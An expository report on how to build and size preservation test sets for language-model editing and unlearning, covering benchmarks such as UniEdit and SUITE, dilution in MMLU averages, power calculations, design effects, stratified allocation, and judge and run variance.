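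For each chosen entity, UniEdit's program picks one fact at random as the edit. To create the locality question, it starts from the edit's subject, relation or object, or from a random entity, and finds a different fact containing it. For example, one edit is about the meteorite Alkali, which was discovered in Nevada. A locality question could start from another fact about Alkali, the place where a different meteorite was found, or a fact about Nevada. The program can extend this fact into a chain of several facts, as long as the chain doesn't contain the whole edited fact. The language model DeepSeek-V3 turns the result into sentences, which then go through automated checks and human evaluation.

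This procedure has a program choose the facts, which addresses people's habit of writing the best-known questions first. It also keeps the most common kinds of entity in Wikidata from dominating the test. But drawing equally from 25 domains is still a choice about how to weight them. The probability of drawing a given item changes after every draw, so it is hard to state exactly, though running the program many times would give an estimate.

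Each edit comes with only one locality question, which is the main limitation for a developer with one edit to check. Results averaged over thousands of edits can show how an editing method usually behaves, but the developer can't use them to tell what happened to Alkali's other facts after one particular edit.

UniEdit's results also show how much the choice of neighbors matters. The editing method AlphaEdit had a locality score of 97.6 percent on GPT-J in UniEdit. When Huang and colleagues tested the same method on the same model with RippleEdits, it broke most of the facts that should have stayed the same. The edits and scoring rules differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the questions alone. Still, the RippleEdits questions were about facts close to the edit, while many of UniEdit's share only one element with it or none. In UniEdit, Chen and colleagues found that questions sharing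 both the relation and the object were harder than those sharing only the object.

### Dilution in a broad exam

A broad exam can include the damaged subject and still barely register the damage. If a subject makes up a share s of the average and the model loses d points on it, the average falls by s × d. MMLU has 57 subjects. With equal weights, a 30-point fall in one of them lowers the average by

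30 / 57 = 0.53 points

Many reports average over questions rather than over subjects, which gives more weight to subjects with more questions. Medical genetics has 100 of the 14,042 test questions, so a 30-point loss there lowers the average by only 0.2 points. The same loss in professional law, which has 1,534 questions, lowers it by 3.3 points.

*Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (Xiong, Tan and Chen, 2025) suggests that a more specific test can reveal differences between editing methods that MMLU does not. It studied edits that teach a model a whole passage instead of a single fact. Earlier researchers had tested the locality of such edits by asking a few MMLU questions after each one. On Llama2-7B-Chat, no method had changed accuracy by more than 1.2 percent from its original level, which made the methods almost impossible to tell apart.

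Xiong and colleagues wrote a test with three locality items for each of 1,975 edits, or 5,925 items in total. One item uses a Wikipedia document on a related subject, after a check that it doesn't contain the edited facts. Another uses a random document from outside the 100 most relevant ones, and the last is a single unrelated fact. The test measures how closely the model's output after the edit matches its output before, with 100 meaning no change.

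On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the seven methods in the main comparison scored between 47.9 and 63.1 for shared wording on one of the two datasets. This spread is much wider than 1.2 percent, but the two aren't directly comparable because the models and some of the methods differed, and rewording a correct answer lowers a wording score but not a multiple-choice score. A single edit may also have had very little effect on academic knowledge, in which case the flat MMLU results were accurate for the questions asked.

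Their overall score causes another kind of dilution because it averages success on the edit, success on rephrased questions and locality. Near-perfect results on the edit itself put their best version of ordinary fine-tuning first on this dataset with 82.4, even though its locality score of 50.0 was the second lowest of the seven.

### The same models on a narrow and a wide test

An experiment that Peleg and colleagues published with SUITE in July 2026 gives the most direct evidence of how much a preservation set can miss. They took models whose knowledge of the Challenger disaster had been removed and tested each on a narrow preservation set and a wide one.

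The wide set is SUITE. For each of its four targets, the researchers listed 25 facts for the model to forget. Gemini 3 Pro then proposed subjects in tiers of decreasing closeness to the target, and people checked them. For the Challenger target, tier 0 is the shuttle apart from the disaster. Tiers 1 to 5 are the Columbia disaster, the Apollo 1 fire, Chernobyl, Apollo 13 and Voyager 2's flight past Uranus. Tiers 6 to 10 include the Hindenburg and the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows bridge. Tiers 11 to 15, which include the Apollo 11 mission and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, provide questions for testing but not for training.

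SUITE also has three groups of questions outside the tiers. *Syntactic* questions reuse the wording of a target question with different content, as in "How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100m?" *Lexical* questions use a word from the target in another sense, like the one about Challenger Deep. The third group tests general knowledge. The table gives the blueprint for the Challenger test, where the sizes of these three groups follow from the averages that Peleg and colleagues report.

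| Part of the test | Questions | Share of the average (%) | Original model's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shuttle itself (tier 0) | 25 | 3.8 | 44.0 |
| Ten subjects with related training questions (tiers 1–10) | 250 | 38.5 | 33.2 |
| Five subjects for testing only (tiers 11–15) | 125 | 19.2 | 64.8 |
| Syntactic | 100 | 15.4 | 36.0 |
| Lexical | 50 | 7.7 | 70.0 |
| General knowledge | 100 | 15.4 | 86.0 |

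The narrow set imitates LKF, an earlier benchmark that two of the same researchers helped write. The narrow set covers only tiers 1 to 5, and its test questions reword the 125 retain questions from training. All the models in the next table started as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and were trained on the narrow set's forget and retain questions. PDU treats unlearning as an optimization problem with constraints, and JensUn++ is the researchers' own improved version of JensUn. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

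| Model | MMLU | Narrow test: retain questions from training | New questions, same five subjects | Ten other subjects (tiers 6–15) | Syntactic | All 650 SUITE questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.0 | 27.7 | 36.0 | 47.6 | 36.0 | 51.1 |
| Gradient difference | 56.8 | 44.9 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 6.0 | 23.8 |
| NPO | 56.7 | 76.5 | 20.8 | 38.0 | 26.0 | 40.8 |
| PDU | 57.3 | 46.4 | 24.0 | 34.0 | 20.0 | 39.5 |
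| RMU | 57.2 | 26.1 | 37.6 | 44.8 | 34.0 | 46.9 |
| JensUn | 58.3 | 26.9 | 36.0 | 43.2 | 24.0 | 45.7 |
| JensUn++ | 58.5 | 24.1 | 32.0 | 43.2 | 36.0 | 47.1 |

Gradient difference's score rose from 27.7 to 44.9 percent on the narrow test but fell from 36.0 to 13.6 percent on new questions about the same five subjects. The narrow test also ranks the methods in nearly the reverse order of the full set. NPO, PDU and gradient difference are the top three on the narrow test and the bottom three on the full set, while JensUn++ is last on the narrow test and first on the full set.

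The reversal happens because NPO, PDU and gradient difference train on the correct answers to the retain questions, while the other three methods train toward the original model's behavior, including its mistakes. The narrow test therefore mostly measures which methods trained the model on its answers.

The syntactic questions add some support for a separate stratum based on form, which earlier evidence supported only weakly. JensUn lost a third of its score on these questions but only 9 percent on tiers 6 to 15. Gradient difference, NPO and PDU also lost a larger share on syntactic questions than on those tiers, while RMU lost about the same share on both. These results cover only one target, and the retain set had no syntactic questions to protect performance on them.

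### A gap that dilution doesn't explain

All six altered models scored within 1.3 points of the original on MMLU, even though gradient difference lowered the full SUITE average by 27.3 points. Dilution can't fully explain this gap, because the gradient-difference model also fell from 86 to 64 percent on SUITE's general-knowledge questions, which are about as far from the topic of the space shuttle as MMLU's are.

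Peleg and colleagues removed all four SUITE targets, one after another, from a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, and the result was even clearer. With PDU, the MMLU score went from 79.8 to 78.5 percent, but SUITE's general-knowledge score fell from 89 to 44. The scores most likely diverged because MMLU offers four answer options, whereas SUITE requires the model to write the answer. Zephyr's scores diverged similarly after removal with gradient difference. Adding more MMLU questions would not reveal this damage.

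### Training on the wide set, and the limits of SUITE

Peleg and colleagues then trained the methods on SUITE's own forget and retain questions, which have the same kinds of neighbor as the test but share no questions with it. The average for gradient difference rose from 23.8 to 45.2 percent and PDU's from 39.5 to 46.8, while NPO's fell from 40.8 to 39.8. They conclude that training data matters at least as much as the method. This is probably right in general, but they also chose new settings for each method, including a learning rate for gradient difference that was a tenth of the earlier one, so the gains can't be attributed to the data alone.

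The researchers chose those settings by comparing results on the Challenger topic, including scores on its preservation questions, so the later Challenger scores are somewhat optimistic. They did not use the other three targets (the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship) to choose the settings. After all four removals with JensUn++, the averages for those three were 0.3 to 2.0 points below the original Llama model's, which is fairly good evidence that the result extends beyond Challenger.

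SUITE's averages can also understate damage. In a separate experiment, the researchers used JensUn++ to remove all four targets at once from a different model, Ministral 3. The overall average fell only from 53.1 to 51.3, but the score on tier 0, the 75 questions on the targets' own subjects, fell from 38.7 to 22.7, or from about 29 correct answers to 17. Tier 0 makes up less than 4 percent of the test, so even if the original Llama model lost all its knowledge of the shuttle, its Challenger average would fall by only 1.7 points.

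The tiers are also more useful as separate subjects than as a scale of distance. The test flights of Enterprise, another space shuttle, are in tier 6, farther away than Chernobyl. For the Salem witch trials, tier 2 covers places named Salem, which are close in wording but not particularly in meaning. Peleg and colleagues acknowledge that another language model ranked the tiers by closeness, with human corrections.

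SUITE may have blind spots, although the reported tests with adversarial questions did not reveal any. Those questions were disguised versions of the target questions, such as French translations and riddles, so they could only reveal knowledge that the model had failed to forget, not kinds of neighbor missing from SUITE. Finding those would require questions about subjects and tasks outside SUITE.

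### Comparing methods and approving a model

Most people who build these benchmarks do so to compare methods, and they don't claim to certify a particular model. With a fixed set, every method faces the same questions, so a new method's results can be compared directly with older ones. A fixed set also saves time. Testing one altered model on one SUITE target takes about 45 minutes, but the researchers needed 96 hours to find good settings for the methods on one model. Writing new questions for every run would make such a search impractical.

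Even if a question set is too easy to give an accurate domain score, it will still rank methods correctly if it raises all their scores by the same amount. MMLU works well enough for ruling out models that have collapsed. When Peleg and colleagues trained a model with RMU at too high a learning rate, its MMLU score fell to 23.5 percent, which is no better than guessing.

Overlap between the test questions and the retain set can also be legitimate. TOFU's 4,000 questions cover every fact about its invented authors, so testing the retained authors comes close to testing a whole small domain. If the claim is that the model still knows the data its owner wants to keep, retraining on that data is an acceptable way to make it true. A good score on the retained authors doesn't show that knowledge outside the retain set survived, which is partly why TOFU also includes questions on real authors and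 world facts.

The defense is weaker for the narrow Challenger test, which also failed at comparing methods. Some methods involved training on the right answers and others didn't, so the test's bias depended on the method. Anyone using a benchmark to choose a method should therefore at least check that the test questions aren't rewordings of the training questions.

Approving a model for release requires questions about that model's target and its users. Peleg and colleagues recommend adjusting the number of subjects and questions to the task, and suggest asking the model which subjects are close to the target. Its answers could help people fill in a blueprint, but people would still have to check for subjects it left out. A hospital would have to do much of this work itself, since none of SUITE's four targets is a branch of medicine and none of MMLU's 57 subjects is infection control.

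## How many questions to ask

How many questions a hospital needs when it writes its own preservation set depends on what it wants to learn. About 750 questions can be enough to estimate a model's average loss across all of medicine, but far too few to find a rare failure. Even a set that is large enough overall may have too few questions on the subject that matters most to the hospital.

### Estimating the average loss

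Suppose a tester draws n questions at random from the domain and gives them to both the original model and the altered one. Let b be the share of questions that only the altered model gets wrong, and c the share that only the original gets wrong. With losses scored as 1, −1 or 0 as before, the average loss is b − c.

The margin of error depends on how much the losses vary from question to question. Squaring a loss gives 1 for any changed answer and 0 for any unchanged one, so the average square is b + c. The variance of a single loss is the average square minus the square of the average, and averaging over n independent questions divides it by n:

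variance of the average loss = [b + c − (b − c)²] / n

The standard error is the square root of this, and a 95 percent margin extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. To take invented numbers, let b be 0.06 and c be 0.02, which makes the average loss 4 points. The top of the fraction is 0.08 − 0.0016 = 0.0784, and its square root is 0.28. A margin of 2 points then requires

1.96 × 0.28 / √n = 0.02

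which gives n = 753.

Giving each model its own random set of questions would take far more questions than giving both models the same set. If the original model's accuracy is 60 percent and the altered model's is 56 percent, the variance of the difference is (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.56 × 0.44) / n, or 0.4864 / n. The same 2-point margin then takes about 4,700 questions for each model. Most of that variance comes from differences in difficulty between questions, which cancel out when both models answer the same ones.

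Asking both models the same questions reduces the number needed, and the reduction is larger when the models agree more often. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared models on a public leaderboard and found that shared questions cut the number required by a median factor of 2.15. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) found a factor of about 4.2 across 1,707 comparisons of models with compressed versions of themselves. An unlearned model is also a version of the original, so the reduction should often be large, though it would be smaller for a badly damaged model, which would agree with the original less.

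To plan a test, the tester has to guess b + c, the share of answers that will change. In Singh's comparisons the median share was 12 percent, and the middle half ran from 6.4 to 22.5 percent. Unlearning can change more than the median. Gradient difference lowered accuracy by 22.4 points on new questions about the five subjects nearest the Challenger disaster, so at least 22.4 percent of those answers must have changed. A trial run of a hundred questions on the developer's own model would give a better estimate than either figure.

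The table gives the number of questions needed for each margin of error at 95 percent confidence. The numbers are slightly too high because the calculation leaves out the (b − c)² term.

| Share of answers that change (b + c) | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1,537 | 385 | 62 |
| 0.08 | 3,074 | 769 | 123 |
| 0.20 | 7,684 | 1,921 | 308 |
| 0.40 | 15,367 | 3,842 | 615 |

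A test with a 2-point margin will often miss a 2-point loss. If 8 percent of answers change, a test with 753 questions will find a true loss of 2 points statistically significant only about half the time. Finding it 80 percent of the time takes about 1,560 questions, because the true loss then has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 to reach significance and 0.84 to do so in four tests out of five). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a general formula of this kind and suggests, from an example with made-up but reasonable inputs, that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions.

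*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that losses below the planned size are still detectable, but the test will miss them more often, so a developer can't take a non-significant result as evidence that nothing changed. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found none with an acceptable difference stated in advance.

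### A small loss and a large one in SUITE

The Challenger results include one loss that the test was too small to confirm and another that showed clearly on far fewer questions. On the 125 new questions about the five nearest subjects, JensUn++ went from 45 correct answers to 40. The standard check is *McNemar's test*, which uses only the answers that changed and gives the probability of a split at least that uneven if losses and gains were equally likely. The evidence for a real loss would be strongest if exactly five answers changed, all for the worse. Five coin tosses land the same way 6.25 percent of the time, so even then the result would miss the usual 5 percent threshold.

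After JensUn, the model lost all 11 of the answers it had known about the shuttle itself. This is much clearer evidence, because eleven coin tosses all land the same way only about 0.1 percent of the time. A small set of questions is enough to show that a removal has erased a subject, but detecting a loss of a few points takes hundreds of questions.

### Lost answers that the average hides

The average loss can be zero even if many answers have changed. In 145 of Singh's comparisons the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. Gains on some questions may also not make up for losses on others. If a hospital's model loses 6 percent of its answers about drug doses, for example, a 2 percent gain elsewhere is little help. A tester should therefore report b and c as well as the difference between them.

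Some of the changed answers may have nothing to do with the removal. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. To measure this, the tester can ask the original model the questions twice and count how many answers change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares a model with itself in this way.

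Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Repeating questions doesn't reduce the error from having chosen those 198, so more repeats soon stop helping. Miller advises against reducing the model's randomness just to get steadier scores, because doing so can change the behavior being tested and may even increase the variation between questions.

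### Ruling out rare damage

A tester may care less about the average than about whether the removal has ruined some small part of the domain. Suppose that n random questions show no loss at all. If a share p of the answers in the domain were lost, the chance of seeing none of them would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

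If a model answers n questions without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. In a preservation test, a model that answers 50 questions without a failure could still fail about 6 percent of such questions.

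The limit depends on how many of the questions could have revealed a loss. If the original model answered only 30 of the 50 correctly, only those 30 can reveal a loss, and the limit rises to 9.5 percent of the answers the model used to get right. The tester also has to apply the rule to each group separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* does for age groups in drug trials. Four groups with 50 clean answers each can't rule out a 6 percent loss in any one of them.

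The same formula shows how many topics to cover. If a removal has damaged 1 percent of topics, 100 random topics will include none of the damaged ones 37 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). To bring that down to 5 percent, the tester needs

log(0.05) / log(0.99) = 298.1

or 299 topics after rounding up.

This assumes that the test detects the damage in every damaged topic it includes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see a report that a treatment caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. Suppose the model has lost 30 percent of its answers on a damaged topic. One question on that topic has a 30 percent chance of revealing the damage, so if 1 percent of topics are damaged, a question on a random topic has a 0.3 percent chance. The tester would need to ask one question on each of 998 topics to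 have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one lost answer.

With five questions per topic, 359 topics would be enough, but that requires 1,795 questions. Spreading questions over more topics takes fewer questions to find a damaged topic, but makes it harder to recognize. If the altered model also gets 2 percent of its other answers newly wrong at random, the 998 questions will produce about 20 stray losses along with about 3 from damaged topics. Asking five questions per topic separates the two much better, because a damaged topic shows at least two losses 47 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent for an undamaged one.

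### Several questions on one topic

All of the calculations for the average loss assumed independent questions. Five questions about tuberculosis are not independent if a removal tends to spoil either most of them or none. Let r be the correlation between the losses on two questions about the same topic, and m the number of questions per topic. The variance of the average over one topic's questions is made up of m separate variances and m(m − 1) pairings, each of which contributes r times as much as a variance. Compared with independent questions, the total is larger by a factor called the *design effect*:

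1 + (m − 1)r

With five questions on each of 100 topics and an invented r of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 500 questions are worth 500 / 2.2, or about 227 independent ones. Adding more questions on the same 100 topics can never make the set worth more than 100 / 0.3, or about 333 independent questions. Two questions on each of 250 topics, also 500 in total, would be worth about 385.

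Real tests can have large design effects. Miller found that the correct standard error for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, was about three times the one that treated all the questions as independent. The test is therefore only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, the correction was only 10 percent. These figures are for the scores of single models. A preservation test needs the correlation between losses, which could be higher or lower. JensUn's results on the shuttle suggest that it can be very high.

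Ignoring correlation between questions can change a conclusion. Kotawala compared the nine pairs of neighboring models in the top ten on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Four of the gaps were too small for the benchmark to resolve when every question was treated as independent, and that number rose to six when questions were grouped by subject. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that a 2026 analysis by Messing found that typical evaluations understate standard errors by 40 to 60 percent.

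A tester who doesn't want to estimate r can resample the results thousands of times, each time drawing whole topics at random with replacement and recalculating the average loss. The spread of these averages gives the margin of error. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) does this for a test of whether AI agents can forget information about a user, drawing complete user histories because the questions about one user are related.

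The correction applies if the topics are a sample from a larger set. If SUITE's 250 questions on ten nearby subjects were used to estimate side effects on nearby subjects in general, they would be worth only about 30 independent questions at r = 0.3. The correction isn't needed for estimating side effects on just those ten subjects, which include Chernobyl and Apollo 13, because the set of subjects is then fixed.

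Jarjoura and Brennan (1982) built this distinction into generalizability theory for tests with a blueprint. In their model, the blueprint's categories are fixed, and the questions within each are a sample. For example, an older version of the multiple-choice US bar exam had 34 questions each on contracts and torts and 33 on each of four other subjects. A new edition would have different questions on the same six subjects, so the choice of subjects adds no error to the score. Similarly, a hospital can treat infection control and immunology as fixed, and the diseases it asks about within each as a sample.

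### Dividing the questions among strata

After choosing the categories, the tester has to decide how many questions to ask in each. Suppose the tester has 1,000 questions to divide among four categories, with the invented weights and changed shares in the table. The nearest category might again be infection control.

| Stratum | Weight | Share of answers that change | Proportional | Neyman | Equal |
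|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0.05 | 0.40 | 50 | 108 | 250 |
| Near | 0.15 | 0.20 | 150 | 228 | 250 |
| Far | 0.30 | 0.10 | 300 | 323 | 250 |
| Farthest | 0.50 | 0.04 | 500 | 341 | 250 |

Proportional allocation gives each stratum questions according to its weight. *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, makes the standard error of the overall average as small as possible. The overall variance is the sum, over the strata, of

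W² · S² / n

where W is a stratum's weight, S² is the variance of a single loss in it and n is its number of questions. One more question in a stratum reduces its term by about W²S²/n². If that reduction is bigger in one stratum than in another, moving a question to it lowers the total, so the best division makes the reduction the same everywhere. This happens when n is proportional to W × S. For the nearest stratum, W × S is 0.05 × √0.40 = 0.0316, using the changed share as the variance. The four products add up to 0.2936, so the nearest stratum gets 0.0316 / 0.2936 of the 1,000 questions, or 108.

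The next table gives the resulting standard errors in percentage points.

| | Proportional | Neyman | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Nearest | 8.9 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Near | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Far | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Farthest | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

All three allocations estimate the overall average almost equally well, but their precision for the nearest stratum differs a great deal. Proportional allocation gives that stratum a 95 percent margin of more than 17 points either way, so the hospital could measure a 15-point loss in infection control and still be unable to rule out no change. Equal allocation cuts the margin to about 8 points. A tester who wants to report strata separately should first give each one enough questions for the precision it needs, then divide the rest.

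Suppose the hospital wants a margin of 5 points in the nearest stratum. This takes 615 questions, which leaves 385 for the other strata. If the tester divides those by Neyman's rule, the standard error of the overall average rises to 1.34 points, so its 95 percent margin widens from 1.8 to 2.6 points. This seems a good trade for a hospital worried about infection control.

Neyman allocation also relies on a guess about where the damage will be. It gives very few questions to a stratum the tester expects to be unharmed, and those might be too few to correct the guess if it is wrong. Equal allocation is safer when the guess is poor.

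Dividing a test into many small strata can leave too few questions in each to compare systems reliably. *PolyRoute* (2026) has 322 questions across twelve languages, or about 26 per language. If two systems differ on a quarter of the questions in one language, their accuracies would have to be 34 points apart for the test to detect the difference reliably at the stricter 1 percent significance level. *PolyRoute* therefore doesn't rank systems by language.

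Each additional stratum also adds a chance of a false alarm. With four unharmed strata and a 5 percent threshold for each, at least one will appear damaged about 19 percent of the time. *K-Bench* (2026), an unlearning benchmark for AI agents, corrects for the number of comparisons separately in its tests of forgetting and its tests of damage. A stricter threshold in each stratum requires more questions, which is a reason to define only strata that someone will use.

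### Error from judges and runs

More questions reduce only the error that comes from the choice of questions. If answers are long enough to need a judge, another judge might have scored them differently. Repeating the removal with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) might also have produced a model with different damage. Generalizability theory splits the error into these sources so that the tester can see which one matters most. In a simple form, which leaves out the interactions between them, the squared standard error of the loss is

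V(items) / n(items) + V(judges) / n(judges) + V(runs) / n(runs)

where each V is the variance from one source and each n is how many items, judges or runs the test includes.

Suppose the single-question variance is 0.0784, as calculated earlier, or 784 when losses are in percentage points. Suppose also that the average loss has a standard deviation of 2 points across judges and 3 points across runs (both numbers are invented).

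| Items | Judges | Runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 1 | 1 | 3.7 |
| 7,500 | 1 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 750 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

Asking ten times as many questions would barely reduce the error, because judges and runs contribute 13 of the 14 units of variance. Adding one judge and two runs would reduce the error by about a third. A tester who calculated the standard error from the 750 questions alone would get 1.0 points, which is far too low.

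A developer making a claim about the removal method needs to include the term for variation between runs, though a hospital testing the one model it has bought can drop it. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeated its unlearning experiments on a small model with four random seeds. The results were close for the first few steps, then steadily diverged. The experiments measured how well the model forgot, so the spread in side effects could be different, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to be small.

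Many researchers still train each model once. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) lists its single training seed as a limitation and does not present variation between questions as variation between runs. K-Bench uses three seeds with 200 queries each and pools the results into 600 observations. Pooling gives its tests more data but treats variation between runs as ordinary variation between queries.

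The best evidence on judges is *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, September 2026), a study of benchmarks on which one language model scores the answers of others. Anand collected about 350,000 judgments from nine judge models, which scored 42 systems (14 models, each with three different prompts) from 0 to 5 on questions from several benchmarks. Each judge scored every answer three times. Anand calculated reliability, which here means the share of the variation in the systems' average scores that reflects real differences between them. By convention, a reliability of 0.8 is good enough.

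With a single judge, reliability has a ceiling however many questions the tester asks:

S / (S + D)

S is the variance from real differences between systems, and D is the variance from judges disagreeing about particular systems. Asking more questions doesn't shrink D, because a judge who favors one system's style will favor it on the next question too. D therefore limits how reliable the scores can be. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the limit for one judge was 0.798 under the benchmark's own scoring instructions. Using two judges halves D and raises the limit to 0.89. It also reduces the number of questions needed to reach a reliability of 0.75 from 77 to 30.

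Anand found that better instructions could help as much as more judges. On the same MT-Bench material, a general 0-to-5 scale had a ceiling of 0.623 and needed 18 judges to reach 0.8 with 30 questions. The benchmark's own instructions, which include a wider scale and some reference answers, needed only 3 judges to reach the same level. The choice of judges also matters. Under the general scale, removing three judges that Anand had included as tests, among them a weak model and an outdated one, raised MT-Bench's ceiling from 0.600 to 0.798.

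Judges agreed much more when they saw two answers side by side and chose the better one. The ceiling for one judge rose to 0.986, though this part of the study was small. Judges also favored the answer shown first, so a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. A tester who compares the original and altered models this way should therefore show every pair in both orders. Side-by-side comparison measures judges' preferences, so the tester still needs to score any loss of factual accuracy separately.

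Human judges have the same problem. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three people rate the emoji summaries that eight models wrote for 290 sentences. They calculated that reliability would reach 0.8 with 27 raters, but would never reach it with three, however many sentences they rated. In an ordinary analysis, which treated the three people as the only raters of interest, 19 of the 28 differences between models were significant, but none were when Sadab and Sakhawat treated the three as a sample of possible raters.

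These ceilings don't carry over directly to a preservation test. Anand compared many different systems, whereas a developer compares two versions of one model, which will usually write in a similar style. A judge who is strict with one version will probably be strict with the other, so the strictness cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The judges could still disagree if the removal changes how the model writes, for example by making it refuse more often or hedge its answers. Questions with short factual answers and an agreed answer key mostly avoid this problem.

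To find out whether more judges are worth paying for, a tester can have two or three judges score the same sample of answers from both versions and compare the losses they find. If the losses agree closely, the money is better spent on more questions. However, two or three judges give only a rough estimate of how much judges vary, and two or three runs give only a rough estimate of how much runs vary. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks and estimated the reliability of a combined score at 0.251, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.879. A score with reliability in that range could be anything from useless to very good, even though the study included more than 60,000 scored answers.

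## Which questions to keep and how to score them

A tester who has time for only 750 questions from a pool of several thousand needs a rule for choosing them. Educational testers usually keep the questions that best separate strong test takers from weak ones. This works well for ranking people or models, but a preservation set chosen that way could easily miss damage to one small area.

### The item response curve

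*Item response theory* models the chance that a test taker answers a particular question correctly. In a common version,

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its *discrimination*. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is one half, and the discrimination sets how steeply that chance rises as ability increases. If b is 0, a test taker with an ability of 1 has an 88 percent chance of answering correctly when the discrimination is 2, but only a 62 percent chance when it is 0.5. Psychometricians estimate abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from many test takers' answers to many questions.

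The curve also shows how much one answer reveals about ability. Its slope is aP(1 − P), and the variance of a right-or-wrong answer is P(1 − P). Squaring the slope and dividing by the variance gives the question's *information*:

a²P(1 − P)

A question gives the most information about ability when it discriminates sharply between stronger and weaker test takers and the test taker has an even chance of getting it right. *Enough is enough*, a LessWrong essay on the diminishing returns from adding questions, points out that the information from several questions adds up in full only if ability is the sole reason their answers are correlated. Real answers don't meet this condition, and damage confined to one topic violates it badly, because a model that has lost its knowledge of infection control will fail those questions together, however able it is otherwise.

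Choosing questions by how much information they carry about a model's ability also favors the wrong ones for a preservation test. Suppose two questions have the same discrimination, but the original model has a 98 percent chance of answering one correctly and a 50 percent chance of answering the other correctly. The harder question carries about 13 times as much information about the model's ability. But if a removal destroys the knowledge behind both, the easier question will show a loss 98 percent of the time and the harder one only half the time.

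Questions with high discrimination mostly track general ability, which hardly changes when the damage is limited to one narrow topic. Suppose a hospital's model answers 800 of 1,000 medical questions correctly, including 16 of the 20 on infection control, and removing a capability makes it miss all 20. Its overall score drops from 80 to 78.4 percent. An item response model with a single ability would estimate a slight decline in general ability and predict that the altered model still answers about 78 percent of the infection-control questions correctly.

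Some item response models estimate several abilities per test taker instead of one, but they derive these from differences among the test takers in the data. They would include a separate ability for infection control only if some of those test takers were unusually good or bad at it.

Discrimination is still useful for finding mistakes. If strong models get a question wrong more often than weak ones, the answer key may be wrong or the question ambiguous, and the tester should check it. Low discrimination alone is not a reason to drop a question that belongs to the domain.

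### How consistency narrows a test

Test builders often also look for consistency, keeping the questions whose results agree best with the rest of the pool. This can remove whole topics. Suppose a pool has 70 questions on drugs and 30 on infection control, and that across many models the results of two questions have a correlation of 0.3 if they share a topic and 0.1 if they don't (all invented numbers). A drug question's average correlation with the other 99 is

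(69 × 0.3 + 30 × 0.1) / 99 = 0.24

For an infection-control question, the average is

(29 × 0.3 + 70 × 0.1) / 99 = 0.16

A tester who keeps the 50 most consistent questions will keep only drug questions, even though the infection-control questions are just as consistent with one another. The shorter test will score better on the usual measures of reliability but will not measure infection control at all.

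Psychologists face the same problem when they choose questions for a questionnaire. A 2026 review, *Item Selection as the Cause and Solution to Validity Problems in Psychology*, links informal selection of items to poor coverage and to *jingle-jangle fallacies*. Researchers commit these fallacies when they assume that two scales measure the same thing because they share a name, or different things because their names differ. The first mistake is easy to make with "locality", because the word refers to scores on very different questions in different editing benchmarks.

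The review divides item selection into three stages: defining the universe of items, building a pool that covers it, and choosing the final items from the pool. It recommends using selection to improve validity instead of treating it as a "passive, ritualistic filtering step". The order matters for a preservation set because no statistical method in the last stage can restore a topic that the pool lacks. Some of the aims the review lists for the last stage, such as agreement with related tests and disagreement with unrelated ones, require results from many test takers. A developer with one altered model doesn't have these results but can still use a blueprint to select items for coverage.

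### Shrinking a benchmark

Developers who test many models want a short test that predicts the score on a long one. *Anchor Points* (2023) selects questions whose results represent those of many others. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) adds item response theory. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) chooses questions by the skills they require, and *MINCE* (Das, Patwari and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large a random sample has to be. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) selects whole benchmarks or subjects instead of questions.

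| Method | What it predicts | What the selection uses | Size of the short test |
|---|---|---|---|
| tinyBenchmarks | Average score on a full benchmark | Answers from about 300 earlier models | 100 questions for MMLU |
| Scales++ | Average score on a full benchmark or group of benchmarks | Ratings of each question by GPT-4o, with no earlier models' answers | 71 to 287 of 28,659 questions in the main test |
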